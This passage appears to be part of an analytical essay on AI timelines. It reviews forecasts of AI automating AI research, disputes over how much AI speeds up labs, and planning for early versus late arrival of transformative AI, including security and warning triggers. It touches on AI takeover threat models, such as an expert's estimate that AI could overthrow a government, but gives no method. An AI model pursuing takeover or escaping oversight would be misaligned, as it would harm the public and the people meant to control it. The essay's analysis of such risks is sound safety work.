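The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, had AI taking over AI research in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than its whole staff of human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that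 their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, but a forecast that moved by more than a year in three months could easily move again.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of a company's overall progress requires a much larger boost to its researchers' labour. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so if better methods account for all the acceleration, researchers must find those methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses that the increase must be about tenfold, because each new discovery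 is harder than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent.

AI's share of the acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers will also buy more computing for their experiments. In the model he uses, doubling labour alone raises the pace of software progress by 46 percent, doubling experimental computing alone raises it by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. After accounting for the extra computing, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he is right, further acceleration depends partly on how fast factories can produce chips.

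### Fast distribution and permanent harm

AI also reaches customers faster than most earlier technologies did. A utility needed a new plant for each additional gigawatt, but an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers at once if it has enough chips to run it. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release.

Most of the older failures cost people money, jobs or time, and societies recovered from them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears a worse outcome from AI. Interviewed by Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He thinks humanity would find it hard to recover. This is one expert's judgement, and there is no record of similar events to test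 it against. The absence of a disaster that killed everyone from the historical record offers little reassurance, because nobody would have survived to record one.

### Slow change in factories and offices

Electric motors are the standard example of a technology that worked long before it raised output. In a 1990 study, the economist Paul David described how steam-powered factories ran their machines by belts from long rotating shafts. At first, many owners who adopted electricity just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But the old factories still worked, so many owners waited to make this change until they needed new ones.

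The first power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share passed half only around 1920. David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the increase in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. This does not prove that motors caused the increase, but it fits the long delay in their adoption.

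In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI might find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to work on shortening such delays instead of treating them as permanent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

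Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it cannot settle whether success carries over.

David's example applies well to hospitals, banks and factories, but less well to AI companies, which can change their own methods without waiting for customers. It also offers little reassurance about crime or sabotage, since a hacker can use AI to attack a hospital that has not yet reorganised to use it. AI that improves quickly could therefore do serious harm well before it produces most of its economic benefits.

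Physical limits apply to everyone, and some turbines ordered in 2026 will not run until 2031. Cruise showed how quickly a company can lose its permit when regulators stop trusting it. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can sustain rapid improvement for long on a fixed stock of chips. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at roughly 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a plan.

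### Planning for a spread of dates

In March 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *Broad Timelines* by the philosopher Toby Ord. He argues that planners should use a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. He also notes that most forecasters' own ranges are wide. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

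The forecasts in the table concern different events, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Even odds by 2038; 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
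| Erdil, November | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also rejects waiting for certainty, which he expects only once the events are already happening.

He wants governments to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI more than its probability alone would suggest, because they are least ready for it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 percent, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If someone raised that chance to 60 percent after METR's report, the book would keep only 40 percent by their estimate.

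Ord proposes a portfolio across a whole community, so nobody has to pursue every kind of project. Some people would prepare for 2028, while others would train students or build institutions for the 2030s. A broad range of dates does not determine how much to spend on preparing for each, though, and a funder who divides a small budget among too many projects may leave all of them with too little money to work.

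### Do early scenarios deserve priority?

If AI takes over AI research by 2027, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person working on safety could make more difference. Rapid progress would probably also make AI harder to control. People can predict the next two years better than the next twenty. Those who prepare for 2027 can still turn to later dates if nothing happens by 2028, while those who prepare only for 2040 would be too late if it happens in 2027.

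William MacAskill and Mia Taylor responded to this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asked how much people's efforts could improve the outcome in each. They multiplied the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover, because averting an AI takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is likely to go well.

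Taylor put that value at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, where 1 is close to the best possible future. MacAskill's figures were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but were also highest for 2035. Both worried that a few people could seize power in a sudden early transition, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence in a late one. On their figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

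This comparison does not account for how likely each world is. The required cut doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points if someone thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, and falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points if they think 2027 is twice as likely. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast therefore has a much stronger reason to concentrate on early arrival than they had in January.

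MacAskill and Taylor conclude that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on early scenarios. Funders may do more good in the 2035 world, because organisations need time to hire and train people before they can use much more money. Work on making the future better after humanity avoids a takeover seems to matter most if AI arrives later still. They admit that many of their numbers are guesses and that they might have estimated differently on another day. Their argument is more useful for showing what the usual case for early scenarios leaves out than for choosing a year.

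The ability to switch later is also limited, because nobody can compress ten years of training or institution-building into the last year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a plan should allow for something decisive happening in 2027 but still work if nothing does. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year at somewhat below half.

### When different measures pay

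Planners do not need to agree on a date to see which measures could be ready in time.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Transformative AI by 2028 | Transformative AI after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and incident reporting | Weeks to months | Useful | Useful |
| Security | Months to a few years | Very useful | Useful if kept up to date |
| University training programmes | Four to ten years | Mostly too late | Very useful |
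| Long-term contracts for new power plants | About five years | Too late | Useful if demand lasts |
| Laws with fixed technical definitions | From when they take effect | Useful if already in force | Probably out of date |

Everything else in the table depends on measurement and incident reporting, which need constant work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

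Security is more urgent because a company cannot recall a stolen model. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon developed an automated AI researcher, China could probably steal the method for training it. Companies would want to protect valuable secrets even if progress slowed. Kapoor and colleagues also favour spending on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, good backups make a hospital safer whether or not its attacker uses AI.

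A doctoral student who starts in 2026 will probably finish after 2030, but a short course for working security engineers could help within months. Similarly, a data centre can get power sooner by contracting with an existing plant than with a new one.

Fixed definitions let a regulator act without first arguing about what a law covers. They work well if the expected AI arrives early, when it will probably still resemble the systems lawmakers had in mind, but by 2035 developers may be using very different methods. Regular review, as in California's law, lets a state keep a clear rule without relying on the same definition for ten years.

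### When the trigger may come too late

Faster AI progress shortens the warning that a trigger gives. Suppose a warning sign appears 12 months before a danger, evaluators need four months to confirm the sign, and a company then needs six months to improve its security. The company finishes two months before the danger arrives. If AI progress doubles in speed, the sign appears only six months ahead, and the company finishes four months late.

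Anthropic's experience shows that the delay in noticing is real. It was nearly four months before METR published its doubts about whether the company's July models were still below an early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff may have had the same doubts sooner, but outsiders had to wait for METR's review.

Anthropic's higher threshold was also hard to apply. As Cotra explains, it required the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and to have plausible grounds for attributing this to AI. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times includes values below and above two, and Tadepalli disputes the cause. In early November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought METR's evidence showed it already had. A threshold based on pace alone would at least have avoided the dispute about cause.

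Triggers work better for quick responses. A developer can stop a training run within hours if somebody recognises the danger, but it can't train a security team that quickly. So companies should do the slow work in advance and use triggers mainly for steps that are fast but expensive, such as a pause.

Where harm could be permanent, planners can start with strict safeguards and relax them as evidence of safety comes in, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Christiano wants AI companies to take a similar approach and pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. If the danger turns out to be small, people will have waited longer for the benefits. A pause would also be harder to keep than the biologists' was, because AI developers would still have to pay for computing in the meantime.
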